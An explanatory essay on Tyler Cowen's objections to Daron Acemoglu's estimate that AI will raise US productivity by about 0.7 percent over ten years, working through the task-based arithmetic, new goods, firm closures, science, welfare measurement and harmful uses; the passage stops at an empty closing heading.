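# Tyler Cowen's response to Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI"

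## How Acemoglu arrived at 0.7 percent

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on how institutions shape prosperity. Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution. In April 2024 Acemoglu circulated *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which he estimated that AI would raise US productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. Cowen responded the same month with a Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He said he objected to the method, which he called misleading, rather than to the estimate. Both men expect far less growth than many people in the AI industry do.

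Acemoglu was responding to much larger forecasts. Goldman Sachs had predicted in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute thought that AI and other automation together could add between 1.5 and 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in rich countries. Acemoglu's figure is instead the total rise in productivity by the end of the decade, which comes to about 0.07 points a year, as Cowen pointed out. US productivity growth has averaged about 2 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, so the Goldman Sachs forecast would nearly double that rate, while the increase Acemoglu predicted would be hard to detect in the statistics.

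### Tasks and Hulten's theorem

The dispute is over total factor productivity, or TFP, the output per combined unit of labor and capital. Economists measure its growth as the remainder after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital from output growth. If a country's hours of work and its stock of machines and buildings both grow by 2 percent in a year, and its output grows by 3 percent, the extra labor and capital account for 2 of those 3 points, and the remaining point is TFP growth. Better technology raises TFP, and so does anything else that gets more out of the same inputs.

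Acemoglu models the economy as many tasks that together produce a single final good. Firms use either labor or capital for each task, whichever costs less, and capital includes software and algorithms. AI can raise productivity through four channels. Under automation, AI takes over tasks that people do now, such as summarizing text or classifying data. Under task complementarity, people keep the task but get better at it, perhaps because AI handles the routine part so they can specialize in the rest. AI can also deepen existing automation, such as by improving an IT security check that software already runs. It can also make new tasks possible, meaning work or products that did not exist before. The 0.7 percent estimate includes only the gains from automation and task complementarity.

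To get from single tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu uses a version of a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Hulten's theorem holds that, in an efficient and competitive economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by that gain times the activity's share of GDP. Applied to AI, this gives:

**TFP gain = GDP share of the tasks affected × average cost savings on those tasks**

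If bookkeeping made up 2 percent of GDP and became 10 percent cheaper, TFP would rise by 0.2 percent. It would rise by the same amount whether software had replaced the bookkeepers or had merely helped them, since only the fall in cost enters the formula. (For wages the difference matters a good deal.)

The formula has no term for people and machines moving between tasks after relative costs change. The justification for omitting it is the assumption that the economy is efficient. In an efficient economy, the last hour of work is worth the same in every use, so moving an hour from one task to another gains nothing. When bookkeeping gets cheaper, a gap opens between the value of an hour in different tasks, and moving some hours becomes worthwhile. But the gap and the number of hours worth moving are both proportional to the cost saving, so the gain from moving them grows with the square of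 the saving. A saving of 1 percent, or 0.01, yields a reallocation gain on the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or a hundredth of a percent. Economists call such a term second-order and drop it when the change is small.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, compares the shortcut with an exact solution in a similar task model. In its example, AI does 12 percent of the work that people do and cuts the cost of that work by a little over a third. The shortcut gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent, and the exact solution gives 2.9 percent. The exact figure is lower because the model has a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that buyers do not readily replace one task with another when prices change, so the tasks that AI makes cheap shrink as a share of spending. Acemoglu's changes are much smaller, and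 the same kind of error would move his result by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Leaving out the second-order term would therefore not make 0.7 percent badly wrong, at least in an economy that was efficient to begin with.

### The April 2024 arithmetic

The theorem needs two numbers, and Acemoglu assembled each of them from published research.

To estimate the share of tasks affected, Acemoglu started with ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of whether language models and related software could do the tasks in US occupations or substantially speed them up. The researchers produced the ratings with help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Acemoglu combined the task ratings for each occupation and weighted each occupation by its share of all US wages. On this measure, 19.9 percent of labor tasks are exposed to AI, which means only that AI could help with them. The ratings include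 no timeline and don't address whether using AI would be profitable.

Acemoglu filled that gap with a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who had estimated the cost of automating visual tasks. They found that using AI would save more than it cost for 23 percent of the exposed ones. Multiplying 19.9 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of tasks.

This is probably the shakiest step in the calculation, because Svanberg and colleagues studied only computer vision and Acemoglu applied their percentage to all AI. A firm that wants to inspect its products by camera may have to pay for a system built and trained for that one job, whereas a language model is a general product that thousands of firms can rent. The profitable share could easily differ between computer vision and language models.

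Acemoglu based the cost savings on two experiments with early generative AI. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing assignments, and those who had ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-support agents, who resolved about 14 percent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. Acemoglu used the average, 27 percent, as the saving on labor. Tasks also use capital, and he held its cost fixed, so he multiplied the 27 percent by labor's share of total cost, 0.57, to get an overall saving of 15.4 percent.

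The whole estimate then fits on three lines:

- 19.9% of tasks exposed × 23% profitable = 4.6% of tasks affected
- 27% labor saving × 0.57 labor share = 15.4% average cost saving
- 4.6% × 15.4% = 0.71% higher TFP after ten years

The result is a product of several inputs, so it changes in proportion to each one. If using AI were profitable on every exposed task instead of 23 percent of them, and nothing else changed, TFP would rise by about 3.1 percent over ten years, or 0.3 points a year. In Acemoglu's own milder variations, the total rises to around 0.9 percent when he either adds a programming experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, which found larger savings, or allows for further falls in the cost of AI chips.

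The later version of the article, in the journal *Economic Policy*, lowers the estimate from 0.71 to 0.66 percent because Acemoglu changed the labor share. He replaced 0.57 with a figure based on the labor shares of individual industries. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives the new figure as 0.535 and describes it as adjusted for exposure to AI. (Acemoglu is one of the directors of the center, which studies inequality and the future of work.) The change reduces the average cost saving from 15.4 to 14.4 percent, which lowers the total.

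### The deduction for hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks that even these figures may be too high, because the experiments behind the 27 percent covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks have an objective measure of success and don't depend much on context. Hard tasks, such as Acemoglu's example of diagnosing a persistent cough, lack such a measure, and the right decision depends on many details of the case. Without a reliable record of which decisions were right, an AI system has to learn mostly by copying the people who do the job, so he assumed it would stay near the average human level.

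In October 2026, *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, which asks questions and orders tests step by step, correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. The cases were simulated and specialists did not take part, but the assumption that AI performs at the average human level now looks wrong for diagnosis.

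The deduction for hard tasks uses two numbers that Acemoglu calls speculative. He estimated that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy and assumed that savings on the hard ones would be about a quarter as large. The average saving then shrinks to 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or roughly 80 percent, of its original size. That lowers the journal version's estimate from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. In the April version, the estimate fell from 0.71 to 0.55 percent.

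The deduction for hard tasks lowers the estimate by only a little over a tenth of a percentage point across the whole decade, so assuming full savings on those tasks would only add that amount back. The Microsoft result would matter more if it meant that AI could profitably do a much larger share of all work, because that share is one of the numbers multiplied to get the estimate.

### From productivity to GDP

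GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity leads firms to invest, and the extra capital adds to output. The size of the gap depends on how much they invest. Acemoglu's benchmark assumes that the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, because generative AI does not seem to require huge spending by its users beyond what the companies building the models have already spent. In the April version, GDP is then about 1.1 percent higher after ten years. If AI instead set off an investment boom like those that followed earlier automation technologies, the figure would be 1.6 to 1.8 percent.

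The journal version lowers these to 0.93 to 1.16 percent in the benchmark and 1.4 to 1.56 percent with the stronger response. After the deduction for hard tasks, the GDP gain is at most 0.90 percent. Even the largest estimate in either version amounts to less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

### What the estimate sets to zero

Two of the model's four channels contribute nothing to these totals. One is the deepening of automation, which Acemoglu leaves out because, in his view, generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He also leaves out changes in how science is done, which lie outside the four channels. He mentions protein folding and the discovery of new crystal structures as signs of what AI might do in science, but thinks such advances are unlikely on a large scale within ten years.

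Of the things Acemoglu leaves out, new tasks matter most to the dispute. Cowen quotes in full Acemoglu's three reasons for omitting them, but rejects the omission. First, new tasks are much harder to measure, and neither Eloundou's ratings nor Svanberg's cost estimates include them. Second, Acemoglu believes a forecast should leave them out because the industry is focusing instead on automation and on making money online through search and social media advertising. Third, the more beneficial outcomes may require new institutions, policies and regulations that do not yet exist.

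These reasons differ in strength. Difficulty of measurement explains why a number is missing, but it doesn't support zero as the best guess. The claim about industry attention would support a low number if it were true and stayed true for ten years, but the paper's own data cannot test it. The point about institutions makes the gains depend on policy, but it doesn't show that they would be small. Acemoglu writes that new tasks "can more significantly boost productivity", and he treats them separately, in a speculative calculation of the harm that bad ones might do. The phrase "no more than" in his abstract therefore limits only the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply.

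### The same formula with other inputs

Even for existing tasks, economists disagree widely about what values to put into the formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large as Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center compares their inputs with those in the journal version of his paper and with three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of those done with AI | Cost saving | Labor share | TFP gain |
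|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% over ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% over six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% over six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% over six years |

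Aghion and Bunel reach a higher estimate than Acemoglu because all three of their inputs are higher, and the differences multiply. Their exposed share is three times his, their profitable share a little over twice his, and their cost saving about one and a half times his. Using only their 60 percent exposure in Acemoglu's calculation would raise his answer to about 2 percent over ten years. Also using their 50 percent profitable share would raise it to 4.3 percent. A reader who finds each of their inputs only somewhat more plausible than Acemoglu's has moved most of the way from a negligible effect to one of nearly 0.7 points a year.

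The last three rows cover six years, to 2030, and define their inputs differently. Acemoglu's input is the fraction of exposed tasks that AI could perform at a profit, while Korinek and colleagues measure how often people actually use AI for tasks it can do. If AI can review contracts, for example, their number is the fraction of contracts that it does review. They also record the saving as a fall in the logarithm of cost, so 0.30 means a cut of about 26 percent and 0.80 means a cut of about 55 percent. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which they offer as a way of comparing assumptions.

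Their modest scenario is nonetheless close to Acemoglu's. AI performs 4 percent of tasks, compared with his 4.6 percent, at nearly the same saving per task, though the gain takes six years rather than his ten. The modest scenario raises 2030 GDP by 1.6 percent relative to a world without AI, the substantial scenario by 8.3 percent, and the extreme one by 32 percent. These GDP effects are more than twice the TFP gains in the table, partly because automation shifts work from labor to capital and so requires much more capital.

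Korinek and colleagues also include one effect that Acemoglu leaves out, which is that AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas. By 2030 this adds well under one percent to labor productivity in every scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. They regard the result as a likely lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways faster research could feed back into automation. They also include new tasks, but only to replace some of the work that people lose. Those tasks cost the same as the remaining human work and don't raise output by widening the range of things people can buy, so even the extreme scenario includes no value from products that did not exist before.

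## The gains Cowen says the method leaves out

Aghion and Bunel got a result ten times as large as Acemoglu's by putting other numbers into his formula. Cowen objects to the method itself and doesn't think better numbers would fix it. In his April 2024 post, he calls the method "misleading altogether" and says Acemoglu is wrong for reasons of economics. He also seems to find the result too low, since he remarks in passing that a rise of 0.71 percentage points, apparently meaning each year, would be plausible. But much of the post is about gains that the calculation omits, which would come from new products, new kinds of work, the closure of weak firms, and better science.

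### New goods

A formula based on cost savings compares a new cost with an old one, but a product that did not exist before has no old cost. Trade economists treat such a product as having had an infinite price, because nobody could buy it. Cowen argues that a fall from an infinite price can be worth much more than a cheaper way of doing something familiar. His example is Character.ai, where people chat with characters played by a language model. He adds that substitutability matters, meaning how easily people could have used something else.

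That proviso largely determines the size of the gain. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, explain why an infinite starting price does not produce an infinite benefit. Suppose that each 1 percent rise in a product's price reduces the quantity people buy by σ percent. Then no price is high enough to stop sales completely, which is where the infinity comes from. But at very high prices people buy so little that the benefit of those purchases adds up to a finite sum, provided σ is greater than 1. The gain to buyers, as a share of everything they spend, is approximately:

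**Gain from new goods ≈ −ln(1 − s) / (σ − 1)**

Here s is the share of spending that goes to the new goods, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else. When s is small, the gain is close to s divided by σ − 1. The gain is larger when σ is low, meaning that the new goods have no close substitute. If people regard a chatbot companion as much the same as a video game, for example, σ is high and they would lose little by going back to the game.

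Cowen gives no numbers, so this example is not his. Suppose that in ten years 1 percent of consumer spending goes to AI products that did not exist before.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from the formula | Gain if demand is a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% of spending | 0.25% of spending |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.10% |

The last column uses a more cautious method that the economist Jerry Hausman proposed. It replaces the demand curve with a straight line that reaches zero sales at a finite price. Diewert and Feenstra treat the result as a lower bound on the gain and warn that the formula with the infinite price may overstate it. When they applied that formula to sales of frozen orange juice in one Chicago-area store, the gain from new varieties was about six times as large as under a more flexible model of demand.

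If new goods make up 1 percent of consumer spending, the formula gives a larger gain than Acemoglu's 0.71 percent from all cost savings when the elasticity is 2, but adds only about a third to his total when it is 5. US consumers spend more than $20 trillion a year, so reaching 1 percent would take over 800 million chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month, more than twice the country's population. New medicines or household robots could reach it with fewer buyers. The formula also leaves out the gains from free products, because their share of spending is zero however much people enjoy them.

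A gain of this kind might never appear in the productivity statistics. Statisticians measure inflation by comparing a product's price with its earlier price, which they can do only after the product has gone on sale. They therefore usually miss the benefit of its introduction, and measured output and measured TFP usually leave it out too. Official TFP could rise by about as much as Acemoglu predicts while consumers gain a good deal more, in which case Acemoglu would be right about TFP and Cowen about the benefit to consumers.

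In the journal version of his paper, Acemoglu accepts part of the point. He writes that new products and new tasks were both important for electricity and the internet, and that his estimate includes neither. Cowen is therefore right that AI could be worth more to consumers than 0.71 percent. New goods could add a little to that figure or more than double it, depending on a spending share and an elasticity that nobody knew in 2024.

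### New tasks

Cowen points out that the core of Acemoglu's model has only one good, so AI cannot increase the number of goods. That good is produced by N different tasks, though, and Acemoglu represents new products or new kinds of work as an increase in N. He leaves that increase out of his estimate.

The equation gives little information about how much new tasks would be worth. Acemoglu assumes that tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5, so producing the final good requires some of every task. If nothing else changed, adding tasks would reduce output, because the same workers and machines would have to do more of them. (In the new-goods formula, by contrast, any added good makes consumers better off.) New tasks raise output in the model only through a separate multiplier, B(N), which represents their effect on the whole system of production. Acemoglu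 drops the multiplier's dependence on N to simplify the notation and never gives it a value.

Cowen concludes that the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes AI will not do new things, and he doesn't see why such an exercise is worth doing. He is only partly right. Acemoglu's estimate of the gains from existing tasks is small because of the numbers he put into the formula, and Aghion and Bunel got a much larger total without counting new tasks either. The assumption about new tasks lets readers treat a figure for one kind of gain as a forecast of the total.

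Acemoglu thinks the gains he left out could be larger than those he counted. He writes that there are "much bigger gains to be had" from generative AI if the industry reorients itself toward giving workers reliable information, which he thinks might require a different kind of model from today's general-purpose chatbots. With that information, an electrician could trace a fault in unfamiliar equipment, and a teacher could find out which part of a lesson a group of students had not understood. These examples are close to task complementarity, which his estimate is supposed to include. Repairing the same equipment in half the time lowers the cost of an existing task. The electrician takes on a new task only when doing repairs that used to go to a specialist or did not happen at all.

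Zero is an odd guess given the historical record. In a July 2026 episode of Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Acemoglu said that 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do now is related to new tasks, drawing on research by David Autor and colleagues into how work has changed since the Second World War. Spread evenly over eight decades, that is about 5 or 6 percent of all work per decade. This figure covers new tasks from all technologies and measures employment, not productivity, but it is a little larger than the 4.6 percent of tasks that Acemoglu expects AI to affect in ten years.

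Acemoglu's main reason for expecting little from new tasks is that AI companies are not working on them. Cowen calls this "outright wrong" without arguing the point at length. Character.ai is a counterexample of sorts, since people were already using it for something other than automation or targeted advertising. But one popular product doesn't show where most of the industry's money was going. In MIT Learn's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), Acemoglu was still warning that incentives push AI toward automation by default.

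The weakness in his argument is that the companies that build a technology don't decide alone what people do with it. Acemoglu said on the podcast that when Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers introduced robots, they redesigned jobs and created many new tasks, which American carmakers did not. The firms using the robots made the difference. A general-purpose language model leaves even more of that choice to its users. Even if the claim about the industry is right, it supports only the journal version's statement that many good new tasks are less likely to appear quickly. That is a reason to lower an estimate of the gain, but neither Acemoglu nor Cowen made one. Cowen writes only that the gains won't be small.

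### The least productive firms

Cowen also uses the comparison with trade to argue that many of the benefits of AI will come from getting rid of the least productive firms. He says Acemoglu never considers this.

The economist Marc Melitz set out the trade version in 2003. In his model, firms in the same industry differ in productivity, and each pays fixed costs to operate and further costs to export. When a country opens to trade, only its more productive firms sell enough abroad to cover the costs of exporting. They expand and hire, which pushes up wages, and the weakest firms close because they can no longer cover their fixed costs. Their workers move to stronger firms, so the industry's average productivity rises even if no firm has improved.

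AI could have the same effect if well-run firms make better use of it and take customers from the rest. It could also have the opposite effect. Acemoglu notes that in the early experiments most of the gains came from less productive workers. If weak firms benefited most in the same way, AI would help them stay open. (Those experiments compared individual workers, so they are thin evidence about competition between firms.)

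A more basic difficulty is that closing weak firms may add little to output. The reasoning behind Hulten's theorem applies to firms as well as to tasks. In an efficient economy, the last hour of work adds as much value at a firm with low average productivity as anywhere else. The first firm to close was barely covering its costs, and after subtracting both firms' costs, its workers produce about as much value in their next jobs as they did before. Average productivity across the surviving firms can therefore rise noticeably while the country's output hardly changes. Acemoglu was thus entitled to ignore firm closures for small changes in an efficient economy.

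Atkeson and Burstein (2010), in *Innovation, Firm Dynamics, and International Trade*, found much the same thing in a model of trade. In their model, a fall in trade costs could substantially change which firms closed, which exported and how much they invested in better production methods. But it also changed how many new products firms developed, and this offset most of the effect on welfare. In a model like theirs, Cowen could not add a gain from firms closing to a separate gain from new goods, because the two are connected.

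One of two ways around the difficulty is for AI's effects to be large, since the theorem is exact only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended it to larger changes, for which the result also depends on elasticities of substitution and on how industries supply one another. This doesn't necessarily help Cowen, because allowing for large changes can lower the estimate when tasks are hard to substitute, as in the example from Korinek and colleagues.

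The more promising way is to drop the assumption that the economy is efficient. Baqaee and Farhi's *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2017) works out how productivity gains add up in an economy with taxes, markups and obstacles to moving workers or capital. A markup is the amount by which a firm's price exceeds its cost of producing one more unit. Suppose an hour of work costs $40. It produces goods worth $40 to customers at a firm that sells at cost, and goods worth $50 at a firm with a 25 percent markup. Moving one hour from the first firm to the second raises output by $10. Even the first hour moved produces a gain, which would not happen in an efficient economy. Baqaee and Farhi found that US market share had shifted toward high-markup firms over time, and that this had improved the use of resources.

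An effect of this kind could easily be as large as Acemoglu's whole estimate. If AI moved 2 percent of the economy's labor and capital to firms where they produced 25 percent more value, output would rise by 0.5 percent. But the gain depends on where the resources go, and the firms that use AI best may not be the ones where an extra hour of work is worth most. If AI instead moved work away from high-markup firms, output would fall.

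Acemoglu assumes competitive markets throughout. He says in a footnote that a version without perfect competition would not materially change his results, but the formula behind the 0.71 percent depends on efficiency, so that claim needs more support than he gives it. Cowen's claim also needs evidence that AI closes the right firms, and his post has none.

### Science and the ten-year limit

Acemoglu leaves out changes in how science is done because he thinks large advances are unlikely within ten years. Cowen asks how "new science" differs from TFP. In growth accounting it doesn't, because anything science adds to output without extra labor or capital counts as TFP growth.

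Although Acemoglu doesn't spell this out, his calculation can include savings on existing research but not the results of additional research. If AI lets a drug company do its existing research in fewer hours, the formula can treat the saved hours as a cost saving, as it would in any other job. If the company spends those hours on more research and discovers a drug it would otherwise have missed, the formula omits the drug's value.

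Cowen also asks whether better software engineering is new science, and suggests that some of it has already arrived. It falls into several categories under Acemoglu's scheme. Writing the same program faster is a cost saving, and Acemoglu's variation with the programming experiment allows for larger savings. A program that does something no program did before is a new product. A better version of software that already runs without people deepens existing automation. The estimate includes only the cost savings, so Cowen is right that the exclusions cover much of what programmers do with AI.

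A discovery with practical uses raises productivity only after it becomes a product that firms build and customers adopt. Knowing a protein's structure, for instance, does not by itself make anything cheaper to produce. A new drug also has to go through clinical trials, which take years even if AI finds the molecule quickly. These delays partly explain why Korinek and colleagues found that faster research would have so little effect by 2030.

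When the two economists met in July 2026, Cowen predicted that a well-educated 20-year-old who stays off motorcycles will live to 100, partly because of AI and computational biology. Acemoglu found computational biology exciting too, but said that many of the newest drugs predate AI and that none of the companies doing interesting AI-based drug discovery use large language models. Cowen replied that the work was still computational. Acemoglu also doubted that drugs would be enough without better public health. People taking GLP-1 drugs, which cause weight loss, can lose muscle unless they also exercise and change their diets. If Cowen is right about longevity, the benefit would be enormous, but most of it would not show up in TFP, which is calculated from output, not years of life.

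Slow adoption supports both Acemoglu's choice to expect little from science by 2034 and Cowen's complaint about stopping the count there. Cowen writes that if many of the gains come in years 10 to 15, the paper is misleading even if its words are literally defensible. Suppose science adds nothing to TFP for ten years, then half a percentage point a year for the next five. Acemoglu's total of about 0.7 percent after ten years would be correct, but TFP would be more than 3 percent higher after fifteen. Acemoglu states the ten-year limit in his abstract. A government forecasting tax revenue for the next decade could reasonably use his figure, but someone deciding how much to invest in AI research could not, because most of the return would come after the forecast ends.

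## Cowen's objections on welfare, harmful uses and past productivity

Acemoglu and Cowen also disagree about how much better off AI makes people, which even a correct TFP forecast would not settle. Their disagreement starts with whether TFP is the right measure.

### Productivity and welfare

In the April draft, Acemoglu wrote that "what is relevant for consumer welfare is TFP, rather than GDP", because the additional investment comes out of consumption. Cowen objected that this redefines all of welfare economics in one sentence. He defines welfare as the sum of consumer surplus (what buyers would have paid beyond the price) and producer surplus (what sellers receive beyond their costs).

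Acemoglu's statement does follow from his model, which has a single good and one household representing all consumers. The household either consumes what the economy produces or turns it into capital. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year, and AI lets the same workers and machines produce 101. The household is better off by 1 unit. Suppose firms also respond to AI by using 2 units of output to build extra machines. These machines will raise GDP for years. But the household was already saving up to the point where the last unit invested was worth only as much as the consumption given up for it. The extra machines therefore produce goods with a present value of about 2 units, and the net gain stays at about 1.

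In such an economy, TFP also captures everything in Cowen's sum. Because there is a single good, buyers can gain only by getting more of it. Sellers receive nothing extra, because perfect competition makes the price equal the cost of production.

The journal version is more careful. There Acemoglu gives a formula for the gain to consumers:

**Rise in consumption = TFP gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)**

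With a capital share of 0.43, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent raises consumption by 1.16 percent. The percentage is larger because consumption is smaller than output. If the economy produces 100 units and 43 go to capital, households consume 57, and 0.66 is 1.16 percent of 57. By the model's measure, then, consumers gain nearly twice the percentage in the paper's abstract. They don't benefit from any further rise in GDP, such as the additional 0.4 points when Acemoglu lets investment respond more strongly and GDP rises by 1.56 percent.

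That is a sensible warning against treating an investment boom as a gain in itself. But Cowen objects that the model cannot support a general claim about welfare. He writes that if its odd welfare economics does follow from the assumptions, that counts against the model, because the paper should be about the real world.

Outside the model, TFP and surplus can differ a good deal. For example, someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would have paid $50 adds $20 to measured spending and gets $30 in consumer surplus, which the national accounts don't include. If serving that customer costs the company $5, it also receives $15 toward its fixed costs and profit. An economist couldn't work out the size of these surpluses from TFP alone, so Cowen is right that TFP is an incomplete measure of welfare.

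For cheaper versions of familiar services, though, the gains in consumer surplus and productivity are roughly equal. If an accountant's cost of doing the same work falls from $100 to $90 and the price falls with it, the client's surplus and the economy's capacity to produce other things both rise by $10. The objection therefore refutes Acemoglu's statement about welfare but doesn't change his estimate of TFP.

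### The energy footnote

Acemoglu applied the same reasoning to electricity in a footnote. He wrote that if AI models kept needing more energy, this would add to measured GDP but "would not be a beneficial change for welfare". Cowen called the footnote wrong, possibly even when the energy is dirty. He argued that when an innovation leads firms to invest more in a service, the cost of that investment does not cancel all of the gain.

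To see where they differ, suppose an AI service is worth $10 to its users and needs $4 of extra energy, with no other costs.

| Case | Value to users | Energy cost | Pollution cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | $10 | $4 | $0 | $6 |
| Dirty energy, moderate harm | $10 | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| Dirty energy, severe harm | $10 | $4 | $8 | −$2 |
| Same service, needing more energy | $10 | $6 | $0 | $4 |
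| Better service, needing more energy | $13 | $6 | $0 | $7 |

Cowen compares the service with no service at all. On that comparison, the energy bill reduces the gain from $10 to $6, so the service is still worthwhile with dirty energy unless the pollution does more than $6 of harm.

Acemoglu's sentence, read literally, is about a rise in the energy that AI requires. If the same service comes to need $6 of energy instead of $4, spending on energy rises, users get nothing more, and the net gain falls to $4. He is right about that case, and that energy is a cost even when it shows up as economic activity. But the footnote doesn't separate it from another common case, in which developers use more computing power to make a model better, as in the last row. The extra energy can then be well worth paying for.

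Its claim about GDP also needs a qualification. Statisticians treat the electricity a data center buys as an input and subtract its cost from the center's sales when they calculate the center's contribution to GDP. The electricity enters GDP only through the price of the AI service, whereas a new power plant counts directly as investment.

Acemoglu kept the footnote in the journal version. He changed its opening from "For example" to "In addition", so energy is no longer an example of his point about investment.

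### Harmful new products

Acemoglu's broader reason for distrusting GDP is that it includes money people spend on harming one another. In *Rot Economics*, an interview with Where's Your Ed At, he gave the example of one person spending $1,000 to hack into a computer and another spending $2,000 to defend it. The spending raises GDP, but neither activity makes people better off. In his paper, he calls such activities "bad" new tasks. His examples include deepfakes, misleading digital advertisements, addictive social media and cyberattacks. To allow for them, he measures welfare as consumption minus the harm they do.

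To estimate the harm, he used experiments on social media by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked US college students how much they valued their own access to TikTok and Instagram for a month, and how much they would pay to get everyone in their social network off the platform, themselves included. Acemoglu reports these amounts:

| Platform | Value of own access, users | Payment to get everyone off, users | Payment to get everyone off, including non-users |
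|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 | $47 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 | $13 |
| Average | $53 | $19 | $30 |

A student can give both answers without contradicting themselves. If nobody else on campus used TikTok, the student would miss very little by staying off it. When everyone else uses it, staying off means missing jokes and plans, and part of the $59 is what the student would pay to avoid that.

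Acemoglu assumed that a platform could collect the full $53 from each user. Every $53 of revenue would then come with a net loss of $19, a ratio of −0.36. He left out non-users because he thought they were more affected on a college campus than in the wider population. Including them would have made the ratio about −0.57.

He next estimated the size of these activities. The revenues of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and Twitter came to $460 billion, or 1.64 percent of US GDP. Spending on IT security added 0.28 percent, and he assumed that attackers spent at least a third as much as defenders. The total is about 2 percent of GDP, which multiplied by 0.36 gives 0.72 percent. If AI created new activities of this kind on the same scale, GDP would appear to rise by 2 percent while welfare fell by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of GDP. One passage of the April draft misprints the loss as 0.072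 percent. The version that *Economic Policy* posted online in October 2024 repeats the misprint, although its introduction gives the correct figure.

The 2 percent figure is less well supported than the ratio. Acemoglu divided the worldwide revenues of Meta and Alphabet by US GDP alone, even though both companies earn more than half their revenue abroad. Alphabet also accounts for two-thirds of the $460 billion, much of it from Google search, and Acemoglu concedes that search advertising may not be especially manipulative. Without Alphabet, the welfare loss would be about 0.33 percent. He also applied the ratio from social media to IT security, which the experiments did not cover. He calls the whole exercise "extremely preliminary" and does not subtract the loss from his main estimate.

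The evidence on social media itself has held up. In the published version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (*American Economic Review*, 2025), Bursztyn and colleagues again found that the two platforms improve welfare on the standard measure but reduce it once the measure includes the harm to people who stay off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues give updated amounts for TikTok in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). Users valued four weeks of access at $55, or $39 if fewer other students on campus used it. They would pay $24 to deactivate TikTok for the whole campus. The resulting ratio is −0.44, close to the −0.47 that the earlier amounts imply.

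This finding complicates the use of consumer surplus, Cowen's preferred measure of welfare. As economists usually calculate it, consumer surplus takes other people's use of a product as given. A student who would pay $55 for TikTok but gets it free appears to gain $55, even if the student wishes that TikTok did not exist. Economists can correct for this, as Bursztyn and colleagues did, but they have to measure the effect on non-users separately.

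Cowen doubts that AI products work in this way. He implies that he uses the image generator Midjourney because he finds it great fun, not because all his friends use it while he secretly wishes it would disappear. To him, people who make songs with AI also seem to be enjoying themselves. He also points out that the paper has no empirical argument that most new AI goods would be harmful.

His examples are good ones, because the students' most common reason for using a platform they would rather abolish was fear of missing out, and a person who makes pictures alone at home doesn't leave anyone out. But some uses of AI do resemble social media. If most job applicants use AI to polish their letters, an applicant who doesn't may look careless, and all of them might prefer that nobody used it. AI-generated videos on TikTok would presumably do whatever harm TikTok does.

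A user's enjoyment is also weak evidence about harm to other people. Someone may enjoy making a deepfake that harms a classmate. Acemoglu's measure includes this kind of harm, although his number for it comes from a study of a different problem.

The ratio of −0.36 therefore has little bearing on AI products in general. Researchers could get a better estimate by asking users of image generators and chatbots the same two questions that Bursztyn and colleagues asked about TikTok. The calculation does show that revenue can rise while welfare falls, which is enough to support Acemoglu's warning about GDP.

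Cowen somewhat overstates the claim he is disputing, since Acemoglu says that some new tasks may be bad, not that most will be. His complaint about uneven treatment is fairer, because Acemoglu put a speculative number on the bad new tasks and none on the good ones. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same criticism and describes the imbalance as part of a pattern of motivated reasoning. Acemoglu's headline estimate of 0.66 percent includes neither kind of new task, so the imbalance affects his paper's tone more than the estimate.

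### Swings in past productivity growth

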